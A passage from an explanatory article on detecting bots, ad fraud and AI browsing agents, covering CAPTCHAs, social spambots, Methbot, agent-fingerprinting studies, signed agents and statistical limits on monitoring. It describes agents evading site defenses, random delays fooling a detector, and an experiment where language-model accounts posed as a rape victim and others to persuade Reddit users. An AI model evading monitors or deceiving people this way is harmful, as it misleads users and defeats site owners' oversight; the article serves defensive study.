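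### What the tests cost people

Even a low false positive rate affects many people on a large site. At the 0.2 percent rate that Chu and colleagues reported, a site with a million human visitors a day would wrongly flag 2,000 of them. Some sites make flagged visitors solve a puzzle, and others block them.

Those mistakes probably affect some people more than others. Of the 30 players in the 2009 study, 26 were under 35, and most were students. Someone who has a tremor or navigates mainly by keyboard may differ from these players as much as a bot does. Neither Gianvecchio and colleagues nor Iliou and colleagues report testing such people. Chu and colleagues' system depended on a script in the web page, so visitors whose browsers didn't run scripts had to solve a puzzle or could not post.

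Iliou and colleagues note that people with disabilities, who sometimes struggle to complete CAPTCHAs, have been among their strongest critics. Blind visitors can choose an audio version, but programs learned to solve those puzzles too, with a success rate of up to 71 percent in one study. Plesner and colleagues report that reCAPTCHA therefore limits how many audio puzzles a user can solve, which also restricts the people who depend on them.

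Tests that rely on browsing history penalize people for protecting their privacy. A person who deletes their cookies, or who has never used Google's services, looks more like a bot for that reason alone. *Dazed & Confused* argues that the real purpose of reCAPTCHA version 2 is to collect tracking data for advertising. The reliance on cookies is consistent with that claim but doesn't establish Google's motive, since cookies also help to recognize returning visitors.

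Under reCAPTCHA version 3, people with too little history can lose access to a service without a chance to prove that they are human. To avoid this, many sites fall back on version 2 when a visitor scores badly. People whom version 3 misjudges then have to solve the picture puzzles, which Plesner and colleagues' bot could also solve.

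## Fake accounts and fake ad clicks: detection by groups and by money

Bot detectors on ordinary websites judge one visitor at a time. During the 2010s, that approach began to fail on social networks and in online advertising because a single fake account or click could look normal. In response, some defenders on social networks compared accounts with one another, and some in advertising looked at how much money each website earned from its visitors.

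### Twitter bots that passed as people

A social bot is a program that runs a social media account, usually while posing as a person. According to *Developments in the arms race between social bots and AI countermeasures* (2019), Facebook removed 1.5 billion fake accounts in six months of 2018, and researchers estimated that 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts in 2017 were bots. The simplest bots posted the same job offer or scam link over and over.

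A more careful kind of fake account appeared during an election for mayor of Rome. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes almost 1,000 automated accounts that a marketing firm ran for one candidate. Each had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of followers, most of them genuine users. The accounts posted a few times a day, mainly quotations, songs and videos, and dozens of real people tried to start conversations with them. But all the accounts retweeted each of the candidate's posts within minutes.

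Cresci and colleagues also collected 3,457 accounts that promoted a mobile app and 464 that advertised products on Amazon. After several years, Twitter had suspended fewer than 5 percent of the accounts in each of the three groups, compared with 99 percent of a group of older bots that posted scam links. Twitter may have recognized some of the surviving accounts as bots but decided that they broke no rule, so their survival doesn't prove that it failed to detect them.

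The researchers then paid 247 Twitter users to classify accounts, with at least three people judging each one. The majority correctly classified 92 percent of genuine accounts and 91 percent of older bots, but only 24 percent of newer bots. The users had first passed a test that included older bots, so the 91 percent partly reflects how the researchers chose the users.

Existing software gave mixed results on two of the groups:

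| Method | Candidate's bots caught | Amazon bots caught |
|---|---|---|
| Paid contributors | 8% | 51% |
| BotOrNot, a public service that scores single accounts | 21% | 95% |
| A 2013 classifier for single accounts | 17% | 41% |
| Clustering by account and tweet features | 36% | 31% |
| Clustering by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94% | 94% |
| "Digital DNA", which compares sequences of actions | 97% | 86% |

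BotOrNot caught nearly all the Amazon bots, so for that tool, Cresci and colleagues go too far in concluding that the latest software could not accurately detect the new bots. The two methods that worked well on both groups of bots compared accounts with one another.

### Comparing accounts with one another

Digital DNA turns each account's history into a string of letters, one for each action. Suppose T stands for a new tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply. Three accounts might produce these strings:

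- TTRPRRTR
- PTRPRRTT
- RTRPRRPT

All three contain the five-action run TRPRR. In such short histories this could be a coincidence, but the candidate's bots and the Amazon bots shared much longer runs than genuine accounts did. The software looks for groups of accounts that share a suspiciously long run and labels those accounts as bots.

Another method compares a whole group of accounts with a normal group. The people who retweet a politician usually joined Twitter at many different times and have widely varying follower counts, whereas the bots' joining dates and follower counts were bunched together. The comparison can reveal that someone has tampered with a group, but it can't identify which accounts are fake.

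Cresci and colleagues argue that a large enough group of bots will always leave traces of automation, however sophisticated each bot is, because the bots share a goal. The marketing firm could give every account its own biography and favorite songs, but the candidate was paying for retweets, so they all had to retweet him. Spreading the retweets over several days would have made the accounts harder to link, but it would also have made his posts look less popular when they were new.

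The evidence for group detection is weaker than it looks in the table. Members of the team that ran the test had developed digital DNA, one of the two successful methods. The other failed as originally published and worked only after the researchers replaced one of its components. They had also labeled the bots by looking for accounts that behaved alike, which is roughly what the two methods do. The test might therefore have left out bots that behaved unlike the others.

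### Wrong labels and easy tests

Social scientists used BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, to estimate how many participants in a debate were bots. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020), Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tracked its scores for 4,134 accounts over three months. They found the scores were imprecise, especially for accounts in German, and changed enough to move accounts across the line between human and bot. Studies that relied on a fixed cutoff would therefore count many people as bots and miss many bots.

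In the Rome test, BotOrNot flagged 21 percent of the candidate's bots and about 8 percent of genuine accounts. At those rates, if a study covered 1,000 accounts and 100 of them were bots, BotOrNot would flag 21 bots and 74 genuine accounts, so more than three quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

Botometer's developers accepted that the tool makes mistakes. In *Botometer 101* (2022), a guide for researchers, Kai-Cheng Yang, Emilio Ferrara and Filippo Menczer recommended comparing the spread of scores across groups of accounts rather than classifying individual accounts with a fixed cutoff. This is reasonable for research on populations, but it doesn't help a platform decide whether to suspend a particular account.

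The high accuracy many detectors achieved in published tests is also doubtful. Hays and Schutzman (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that a few yes-or-no questions about an account worked nearly as well as the best detectors on most public datasets. Models trained on these datasets, even on several combined, did poorly on data from elsewhere. Hays and Schutzman conclude that the detectors had mostly learned how each dataset's makers collected and labeled accounts, rather than what distinguishes bots from people. Intrusion-detection researchers had found the same problem with simulated network traffic two decades earlier.

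### AI-written accounts on a debating forum

Comparing accounts helps only if they do something together. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post comments written by language models on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), the system generated 16 possible replies to a post, used a language model to choose the best, and published it after a random delay. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

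Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it, so the accounts weren't fully automatic. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that they counted 137 times when a user acknowledged changing their view.

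The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers contacted them in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the forum's users in April. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company hadn't known either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

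Reddit's spam filters had nevertheless hidden the comments of 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, according to Administrata. If that figure is right, Reddit caught more than half of the accounts without realizing that they belonged to one experiment.

The accounts showed little coordination. The archive that moderators later released contains 1,532 comments on 1,515 discussions, so two of the accounts almost never appeared in the same discussion. Unlike promoting the Roman candidate, persuading people one at a time didn't require accounts to act together.

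The comments did have a recognizable style. Jaidka and Ahmed found that they disagreed more, appealed to authority more and relied more on outside sources than human comments on the forum did. But they found this pattern in an archive that researchers already knew was AI-written. The style was also incidental, since different instructions to the models could probably have changed it.

### Bots trained against a platform's detector

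The Zurich team had trained one of its models to win arguments, but not to avoid Reddit's filters. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) studied bots that had learned both to persuade people and to avoid detection. Their data came from a five-day experiment on a social network built for research, with 80 bots and 225 recruited people, 86 of whom took an active part. The bots ran four campaigns, including one promoting the safety of genetically modified food.

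The software controlling the bots had learned by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. It gained points for winning followers and shifting their opinions, and lost points when the platform's detector suspended one of its accounts. Participants reported accounts they suspected, without being told whether they were right.

The participants' combined reports identified 51 percent of the bots, and 67 percent of the accounts they flagged were bots. The best version of BotBuster, an existing detector, caught 60 percent of the bots, and 56 percent of the accounts it flagged were bots. Another detector flagged every account and was right 51 percent of the time, so about half the accounts in this comparison were bots, and BotBuster was only slightly better than guessing.

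The participants' result somewhat overstates how well people detect bots, because La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to participants who had proved accurate in the same experiment. A platform would have to identify its reliable reporters from earlier cases. Agreement between participants helped identify bots. Of the accounts with one report, 47 percent were bots, compared with six of the seven accounts with four reports. But nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots, and participants didn't improve over the five days.

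Retraining the detectors on labeled accounts from the experiment helped considerably. For one language model, a score that combines the share of bots caught with the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The bots evidently still differed from people in ways a detector could learn, but they had no chance to adapt to the retrained detectors. The study had no group of ordinary bots on the same network, so it can't show how much of the original difficulty came from adaptation rather than the unfamiliar setting.

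### Methbot and the price of looking human

Advertising fraud has a more obvious purpose. Advertisers pay for people to see or click on their ads, and part of the money goes to the website that shows the ads. A fraudster who sets up a fake website and sends fake visitors to it can collect that share without showing anyone an ad.

Methbot, the best-known operation of this kind, ran from September 2014 to December 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* describes how Aleksandr Zhukov rented more than 2,000 servers in commercial data centers. The servers loaded real video ads on blank pages but reported that the ads were on the websites of more than 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times.

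Other software on the servers imitated the audience. It scrolled, clicked a random number of times, simulated mouse movements as earlier bots had, and sometimes stopped a video partway through. The fake viewers also appeared to be signed in to services such as Facebook. Zhukov leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them in the names of large American internet providers, so that the servers would look like computers in homes and businesses.

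White Ops, an advertising security company, first noticed the operation in September 2015, when it was small, and followed it until its volume rose sharply in October 2016, according to AdExchanger's *White Ops Blows The Lid Off A $1 Billion-Plus Russian Botnet*. It published its findings that December, with a full list of the addresses it had found. The name "Methbot" came from the operation's own code. Krebs on Security (2016) pointed out that addresses supposedly belonging to AT&T and Comcast, which are competitors, had the same Gmail contact. Both signals were incidental, and more careful operators could have avoided them.

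Estimates of the proceeds differ widely. White Ops estimated $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day by assuming that advertisers paid $13 per thousand views, which implies 200 to 400 million views a day. The Department of Justice reported that victims paid a little over $7 million in total, which the network would have earned in three days even at the lower estimate. White Ops estimated what the network could earn, so the court case is the better guide to what it took, although prosecutors may not have been able to prove every loss.

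In 2017, an industry body introduced ads.txt, a public file in which a publisher lists the companies allowed to sell its ad space. This made it harder to sell fake ad space in a publisher's name. The file works as a credential, so it helps even when fake visitors behave convincingly.

### Looking for abnormal profit

*ViceROI* (Dave, Guha and Zhang, 2013), published three years before Methbot became public, proposed a way to detect advertising fraud without judging how visitors behave. It dealt with ads that advertisers pay for by the click. Ad networks, the companies that place these ads, typically pass 70 percent of the money to the website. The networks had been building a separate, secret filter for each known type of fraud, but fraudsters still got around them. TDL4, a network of infected home computers, clicked so rarely on each machine that filters for high volume missed it.

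Dave and colleagues reasoned that fraud has to bring a higher return on investment (the "ROI" in the name) than honest business, because a fraudster risks prosecution and the loss of the account. An ad network can't see a website's costs, so they used the revenue per visitor, which it can see, as a substitute.

The method first adds up the revenue from each visitor to a website over a few weeks. It sorts the visitors by this amount and records the values at 100 regular intervals. It then compares them with the average values for about ten websites that the ad network has verified as honest. The comparison uses logarithms because revenue per visitor varies widely.

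A simplified example with three intervals instead of 100 shows the calculation. With logarithms to base 10, a tenfold difference counts as 1.

| Website | Low-revenue visitor | Middle visitor | High-revenue visitor | Total distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.50 | 0 |
| Honest job site | $0.15 | $0.30 | $0.75 | 0.53 |
| Suspect site | $0.10 | $2.00 | $5.00 | 2.00 |

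Suppose the ad network allows an average distance of 0.4 per interval, or 1.2 in total. The job site passes, although each of its visitors brings in 50% more than the baseline. The suspect site fails, but its low-revenue visitors match the baseline, perhaps because they are real people. The ad network can therefore pay for their clicks and refuse to pay for those in the two abnormal intervals.

Suppose the fraudster bought control of 1,000 infected computers at 20 cents each and earns $2 from each one. The revenue is $2,000 and the cost is $200, so the profit is $1,800. To bring revenue down to the baseline's 20 cents per visitor, the fraudster would have to spread the same clicks over 10,000 computers. Those would cost $2,000, which leaves no profit.

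The protection depends on that price. At 2 cents per computer, the larger network would again cost $200 and the profit would return to $1,800. Dave and colleagues expected competition among sellers of infected computers to lower costs.

They tested the method on three weeks of records from a large ad network, covering millions of clicks. It caught 23.6 percent of the known fraud with a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. Only one of the ad network's nearly 100 existing filters performed better overall, and that one targeted a single known attack. The filters work side by side, so each needs to catch only part of the fraud. UC San Diego, where Dave worked, announced that a major ad network had put the approach into use.

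The method also found fraud that involved no bots. Some browser toolbars redirected people's searches to pages made up almost entirely of ads, and people clicked the ads, often by mistake. A mouse-movement detector would have correctly classified these visitors as human and missed the fraud. The researchers investigated about 100 of the flagged websites and found no obvious false positives, though they couldn't work out how several of the sites operated.

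Dave and colleagues tested how well the method would withstand evasion by simulating fraudsters who changed their behavior. A website that mixed fake visitors with real ones escaped detection once about half its traffic was real. A fraudster who enlarged the network of infected computers escaped only when it was about a hundred times larger, which could cut profits by up to 99 percent. These were calculations on recorded data, and real fraudsters might have found cheaper ways to avoid detection.

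Dave and colleagues recognized that fraudsters could make each computer look like many visitors, but noted that internet addresses are hard to fake. Methbot's operators leased real addresses instead, about 380 for each server. They took $7 million over two years, which is roughly $3,500 per server but only about $9 per address. The revenue would have looked far less abnormal to an ad network that treated each address as a separate household. The disguise was still expensive, since White Ops valued the addresses it found at about $4 million.

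### When the defender doesn't know the goal

Signals tied to a bot's goal are harder to change than incidental ones. The Roman candidate's bots had to retweet him, and Methbot had to collect payments. But the defender has to know the goal before looking for such a signal. Ad networks are well placed to know it because they make the payments fraudsters want. The reasoning behind ViceROI would not apply to a political campaign willing to lose money to spread a message.

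Knowing an account's goal may not be enough to tell whether it is a bot. Cresci and colleagues checked the accounts that retweeted the Roman candidate and found that only half were bots, so retweeting him was weak evidence until they compared the accounts' other behavior. On r/ChangeMyView, the accounts that posted AI-written comments were trying to change people's minds, which is what the forum asks its members to do.

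## AI agents on the open web, 2025 and 2026

Older bots mostly followed a script, and they failed when a page changed or an unexpected puzzle appeared. An AI agent can often handle both. At each step, software gives the language model the current page as a screenshot, underlying code, or both. The model chooses an action, such as a click, and the software carries it out in a real browser.

Website owners can't assume that such a visitor is unwelcome. A travel company may want agents to book tickets for its customers but object to a program that copies all its fares. Some visits combine a person and an agent. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe a shopper who browses a store and then leaves the checkout to an agent. (They work on bot detection at Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers about a fifth of all websites.) The site's owner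 has to work out what is happening from clicks and requests, since only the agent's operator has the transcript.

### Agents that passed every defense

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix et al., 2026) describes an early 2026 test in which six agents tried to use a small website protected in nine different ways. For most of the agents, this meant submitting a short form. Seven of the set-ups used a single type of defense and two combined several. The defenses ranged from robots.txt, a file in which site owners can only ask bots to stay away, to CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools.

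| Agent | Set-ups passed, out of nine |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 9 |
| Claude for Chrome | 9 or 7, depending on the model |
| ChatGPT Agent | 7 |
| Browser Use, on the user's computer | 7 |
| Browser Use, in the cloud | 6 or 7, depending on the model |
| Browser Use, in the cloud, stealth mode | 4 |
| Skyvern | 6 |
| Crawl4AI | 5 |
| Crawl4AI, stealth mode | 4 |
| Crawl4AI, "undetected" mode | 6 |

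Even cURL, a simple download tool that doesn't run a browser, passed three of the nine defenses. The researchers believe Cloudflare's bot-blocking tools let cURL through because the requests came from a university network with a good reputation. A CAPTCHA that required the visitor to find and click a verification button stopped most of the agents.

Yet the agents left traces that could have identified them. Fayolle and colleagues recorded each visitor's internet address, the way its browser set up an encrypted connection, and the properties the browser reported, such as its screen size. They did not examine behavior. Their classifier, trained on part of these data, correctly identified 99.3 percent of the remaining visits as coming from a person, an agent or an older automation tool. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, which no other visitor did.

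The human visits came from two of the researchers' own computers. Some agents ran on the same two computers, so the classifier could not distinguish those agents from people by hardware alone. But the human visits lacked the variety of devices and browsers that real visitors use, so the experiment can't show how many real people the classifier would mistake for agents.

Two of the three stealth modes passed fewer defenses than the same agents did without stealth. Browser Use's stealth mode sent nearly all its traffic from addresses that a reputation service had flagged for abuse, compared with 2 percent in its ordinary cloud mode. Crawl4AI claimed an older browser version than the one that scripts on the page could detect. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found similar contradictions in 89 percent of Browser Use's requests, which combined labels that no real browser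 sends together. A site can notice such contradictions even if it has never seen the agent before.

### Detectors that know only people and bots

A detector trained only on people and bots has to classify an agent as one or the other. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested how four such detectors classify agents. They took their human data from a public collection of more than 14,000 recordings of mouse movements by people solving CAPTCHAs. They generated 5,000 artificial bot records, some with no mouse activity, some with crude movements and some meant to overlap with human behavior. They also recorded 1,025 agent sessions, in which the model Claude operated the Chrome browser through Playwright, a widely used program for controlling browsers. The agent filled in forms, logged in to a site, read Wikipedia pages and did seven other tasks.

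| Type of detector | Agents classified as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a neural network designed for tables of data | 34.5% |
| Random forest, a combination of decision trees | 30.0% |
| XGBoost, another combination of decision trees | 0% |

The two neural networks were unsure about agents. On average, they gave an agent a 63 percent probability of being a bot.

The errors disappeared when the researchers added agents to the training data as a third class. They repeated the test with three types of detector and ten random splits of the data, and in all 30 runs the detectors recognized every agent and never mistook a person or a bot for one.

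Choudhary and colleagues attribute the original errors to the lack of a third class. But they note that a two-class detector would catch agents if its training data included agents labeled as bots, so the missing examples explain the errors better than the missing class does. A third class does let a site treat agents differently from bots, which matters if some agents are welcome. The 30 to 39 percent also depends on the artificial bots, because the detectors learned from them how to tell bots from people.

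The researchers then tested five levels of imitation. The lowest was no imitation, the middle levels used artificial mouse paths of increasing realism, and the highest replayed recordings of real people. The detectors missed none of the 2,299 sessions, but the 1,025 sessions without imitation were also used to train them, so only the other 1,274 are a fair test. No misses in 1,274 sessions suggests a true miss rate below about 0.3 percent, but only for this agent, this automation software and these kinds of imitation.

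### A trace of the automation software

The imitation failed because Playwright gives the browser commands directly. A physical mouse sends the browser a stream of small position changes, and a scroll wheel sends its own stream, but in the Playwright sessions these streams were sparse or missing. Replaying a human mouse path changed where the cursor went, but the session still lacked other events that a physical mouse produces.

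Choudhary and colleagues expected to recognize agents by their rhythm, a burst of actions followed by a pause while the model works out what to do next. They designed four measurements of this rhythm but found they could drop all four without missing any agents. They needed only two other measurements, the number of mouse-movement events per second and the variation in how long clicks lasted. They concluded that they had detected the automation software rather than the model's reasoning.

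They also found that a detector using only the straightness of the cursor's path labeled every visitor an agent. It therefore caught every agent, but with equal numbers of people, bots and agents, two thirds of its alerts were wrong.

The people in this study solved CAPTCHAs while the agent did other things, so a detector could have learned to tell the tasks apart rather than the visitors. The researchers repeated the test without the measurements most closely tied to the task, such as typing speed, and still detected every agent. But they kept the rate of mouse events, which might also depend on the task or on the recording software.

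*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) gives better evidence on this point because it recorded people and agents on the same website. In the study, 56 students and seven agents booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum post. The agents' cursors jumped to each click without moving in between. Agents that typed left less than a hundredth of a second between keys on average, and others pasted their text or filled in a whole field at once. A classifier that used only behavior made almost no errors.

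When a task was missing from the training data, the classifier's score on it fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task (a perfect score is 1). Part of the drop may come from confusing one agent with another, because the classifier also had to name the agent. Adding the browser's reported properties raised the score to at least 0.93.

Not all agents make the cursor jump, either. Kang and colleagues report that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI moved the mouse between clicks and typed their text one character at a time. The two studies tested partly different products, and each product's designers decide how it operates a browser.

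### Why perfect detection may not last

Such traces are incidental signals, since an agent can book a flight without a jumping cursor. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (November 2026) reports that two detectors that judge how visitors fill in forms flagged none of the agents whose software traces and behavior were both disguised, although differences in the timing between actions remained.

This result is compatible with the perfect detection that Choudhary and colleagues had reported in July, when they caught every agent at five levels of imitation. Their agents imitated human mouse movements but left the software's trace in place. Their result therefore showed that those kinds of imitation didn't remove the signal, but not that the signal was permanent. Choudhary and colleagues themselves expected that agents controlling a computer by other routes would probably escape their detector.

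An incidental signal can also disappear when nobody is trying to evade detection. During the study by Wang and colleagues, the browser properties that ChatGPT Agent reported changed several times, probably because of updates. Claude for Chrome normally filled in a text field all at once, but it pressed individual keys when the instructions asked it to type. A site that relied on either signal would have to keep checking that the signal still identified the agent.

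Timing between actions may remain a useful signal for longer, because an agent can't respond to a page until its model has processed it. But people also pause to read, and faster models will shorten agents' pauses. Choudhary and colleagues didn't need their measurements of these pauses to detect agents, so their results don't show how well timing would work alone.

### Telling one model from another

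Timing helps identify which model is operating an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. All the models ran on the same agent software, so it could not explain the differences between them. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolling and key presses with their times.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of four sets of tasks. Scores were 96 percent for the easiest model to recognize, on one set of questions, and 45 percent for the hardest, on a set of shopping tasks. Random guessing would score about 7 percent. The average score rose during a visit, from 27 percent after 10 recorded events to 56 percent after 50 and 72 percent after 100, close to the 75 percent for complete visits.

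The most informative measurements were of the length and variability of the pauses between actions. Adding random delays therefore made the classifier much less accurate until the researchers retrained it on visits with delays. It then relied more on what the agent did, such as where it clicked and how often it followed links. Instructing all the models to follow a fixed browsing procedure had a similar effect. On one set of shopping tasks, the classifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining. In these tests, the defender had labeled examples of the changed behavior to retrain on, and the agents did not change their behavior again afterward.

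A website would have a harder job than Lugoloobi and colleagues, who included no human visitors and assumed that the site already knew the visitor was an agent. A classifier trained with one type of agent software did little better than chance on another, although training on both raised its score to between 0.74 and 0.81. The pauses may partly depend on the computers that ran the models. The researchers tried different serving software for three models but did not vary the hardware or its location.

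The classifier usually did better than chance at detecting models that were missing from its training data. The exception was Seed-2.0-Lite, even though it was the easiest model to recognize from examples. Without those examples, the classifier did worse than chance at detecting it as unfamiliar on three of the four sets of tasks, because its behavior resembled that of other models.

The researchers see the technique mainly as a danger to the agent's user. A hostile site could identify the model and show it hidden instructions known to work on that model, while showing every other visitor a normal page.

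### Monitoring the whole visit

Behavioral evidence takes time to collect. Kang and colleagues combined network traces with behavior to distinguish six agents, people and older web crawlers without error, but their classifier scored only a little over 60 percent after a visitor's first three requests. Wang and colleagues' behavioral classifier kept improving for about three minutes. A single check at login may therefore come too early.

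Cloudflare's response is Precursor, which collects behavioral signals throughout a visit. As Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor*, Cloudflare adds a script to a site's pages as it delivers them. The script records pointer movements, the rhythm of key presses, which part of the page is active and whether the page is visible. It sends these records to Cloudflare at regular intervals.

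Cloudflare's software then checks the records against one another, for example to see whether key presses occur only while a text field is active. The evidence accumulates over the visit, so a bot can't start over by reloading the page. The results adjust a score that estimates how likely the visitor is to be automated, and the site's owner decides what to do at each score.

Elmore and Wolters argue that a bot might imitate a person briefly, but that keeping this up for a whole visit would be much harder and more expensive. This is plausible, since every additional action gives the detector more evidence. But some of the signals they describe, such as straight mouse paths and overly precise clicks, are the same kind of incidental signal that researchers found in 2009. Watching for longer doesn't help if the bot no longer produces these signals.

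Lee and Elmore report that Precursor made 206 million evaluations on more than 73,000 sites in one day. They also report that suspicious behavior often began in the middle of a visit, and that control often passed from a person to an agent and back. They give no error rates, so these figures show how widely sites use Precursor but not how often it is right. Even when it correctly detects that an agent has taken over, the site's owner must still decide whether to allow what the agent is doing.

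The system also observes people. Elmore and Wolters say that it records when people press keys but not which keys, and that Cloudflare doesn't link the records to accounts or lasting profiles.

Another Cloudflare system compares a site's visitors with that site's normal traffic. According to Cloudflare's *Building unique, per-customer defenses against advanced bot threats in the AI era* (2025), a bot that copies content may look ordinary among the trillions of requests the company handles but still stand out on a single site. On a game's site, for instance, most players make rapid requests to find opponents. A visitor who slowly works through the entire player rankings is unusual, even though no single request is suspicious.

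This signal is more closely tied to the bot's goal than a mouse path is, because a program collecting the whole list has to request all of it. It could still split the requests among many addresses, so that each requests only a small part.

In an early trial, the system flagged 138 million requests on five sites in one day. Cloudflare's existing score would have missed 34 percent of all the requests that the new detectors flagged. Some of these may have been false positives, and Cloudflare did not publish a false-positive rate.

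Detection also gives information to people who run bots. Lee and Elmore point out that if a site always blocks bots in the same way, a bot's developer can try different behavior and see what gets through. They plan to let sites choose at random whether to block a suspected bot, challenge it or let it in. This would make the defense harder to study, but people mistaken for bots would get the same unpredictable treatment. They also plan a queue for welcome agents, which would limit how fast the agents can use a site without turning them away.

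### Signed agents and undeclared ones

The other approach is to ask agents to identify themselves. Bots have long been able to put a name in their requests, but anyone can copy a name. Web Bot Auth, an emerging method that Cloudflare and others support, uses cryptographic signatures. The agent's operator keeps a secret number, called a private key, and registers a matching public key. The operator's software uses the private key to sign part of each request, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. Someone without the private key can't produce a valid signature.

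Cloudflare uses such signatures in its Signed agents program, and Fayolle and colleagues found them in ChatGPT Agent's requests. For a site that wants to admit particular agents, a signature is better evidence than behavior. It works as a credential, like ads.txt in advertising, so the site can admit an agent with a valid signature even if the agent clicks mechanically.

A signature shows whose key signed a request, but not what kind of program sent it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) points out that a simple script could send requests under an agent's verified identity. It proposes a test that reverses the CAPTCHA. The site generates a short story and a question about it, which should be easy for a language model and hard for a script. Eight models answered 96.5 percent of such questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The token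 use is intentional, because it would discourage anyone from sending thousands of junk requests.

Xu and Li also tried to recognize agents from their behavior and requests. Their classifiers were right 95.8 percent of the time on average, on data from 12 people, six types of bot and three types of agent. They acknowledge that results from so few visitors only justify further study.

Neither a signature nor a correct answer to a puzzle shows that an agent will behave well. Cloudflare calls a bot or agent "Verified" if it identifies itself honestly and doesn't abuse the trust it has earned. Cloudflare can withdraw that status, but it still has to monitor what the agent does to learn of any abuse.

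Signing is also voluntary, which is the greater difficulty. Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents (Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern) as not taking part in Web Bot Auth, and agents that do take part can choose when to sign. An operator who expects a site to refuse agents has a reason not to declare theirs. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots completely blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Cloudflare already listed Manus as a verified bot, so the controls probably recognized it because it had identified itself.

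A missing signature doesn't reveal an undeclared agent, because people don't sign their requests either. A site that wants to keep such agents out must either distinguish them from people by their behavior or technical traces, or ask every visitor for proof of identity. Fayolle and colleagues expect future defenses to rely more on cryptographic evidence, including tokens that certify a visitor's device. But an agent running in a person's own browser uses that person's device, so it could presumably present the same token.

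## What statistics says about detecting an imitator

The detectors described so far had particular weaknesses, and a better design might have caught more. Statistics can be used to calculate how well the best possible monitor would do, which depends on how much the imitator's recorded behavior differs from normal behavior and how long the monitor watches.

### The best possible test

Let *P* be the probability distribution of what the monitor might record from normal behavior, and let *Q* be the same for the imitator. Any monitor flags some records and passes the others. Its false positive rate, α, is the probability that it flags normal behavior. Its miss rate, β, is the probability that it passes the imitator.

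The total variation distance *V* measures how far apart the two distributions are:

*V* = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

Here *x* stands for one possible record, and Σ means adding up over all of them. *V* is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no records in common. It also equals the largest gap between *P* and *Q* in the probability of any set of records. The flagged records are one such set, so the share of imitators the monitor catches, 1 − β, can exceed its false positive rate by at most *V*. Rearranging gives a limit on the two error rates together:

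α + β ≥ 1 − *V*

The best test reaches this limit exactly, as Bash, Goeckel and Towsley note in their paper on hidden radio signals, *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012).

For the office account and the thief who copies 15 extra files a day, *V* is about 0.55, so the error rates add up to at least 45 percent. The thresholds of 60 and 50 files gave totals of 71 and 47 percent. The best threshold is 47.5, where both rates are about 23 percent, and no other analysis of a single day's count can give a lower total.

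If the imitation is perfect, *V* is 0, and the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to at least 100 percent. A monitor could do as well by ignoring the record and flagging 30 percent of actors at random, which would give a false positive rate of 30 percent and a miss rate of 70 percent.

*V* depends only on the part of the actor's behavior that the monitor records. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) give an example without imitation in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. They had AI agents write programs for several tasks, then changed the environment so that many of the programs failed. A monitor built from records of normal runs missed 5 percent of the failures in Seaquest, an arcade game. In AppWorld, where the programs compiled reports from simulated apps, it missed 61 percent because the changes affected formats and identities that it didn't record.

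The bound also applies to differences in behavior, whether or not they are harmful. In three of the five task domains, the same monitor raised alarms in 52 to 69 percent of cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked.

### What repeated observation adds

One session may reveal almost nothing, but small differences add up. The relative entropy of *P* from *Q* measures how much evidence each observation provides on average:

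*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

The symbol ln means the natural logarithm. *D* is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the observations are independent, *n* of them have a relative entropy of *nD*. According to a result called Stein's lemma, if the monitor holds its false positive rate fixed, the miss rate of the best test falls roughly as

β ≈ e^(−*nD*)

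Suppose an action, such as exporting a customer list, occurs in 1 percent of normal sessions and 1.5 percent of a suspect's. Each session either includes the action or doesn't, so the sum has two terms:

*D* = 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.015) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.985) ≈ 0.00096

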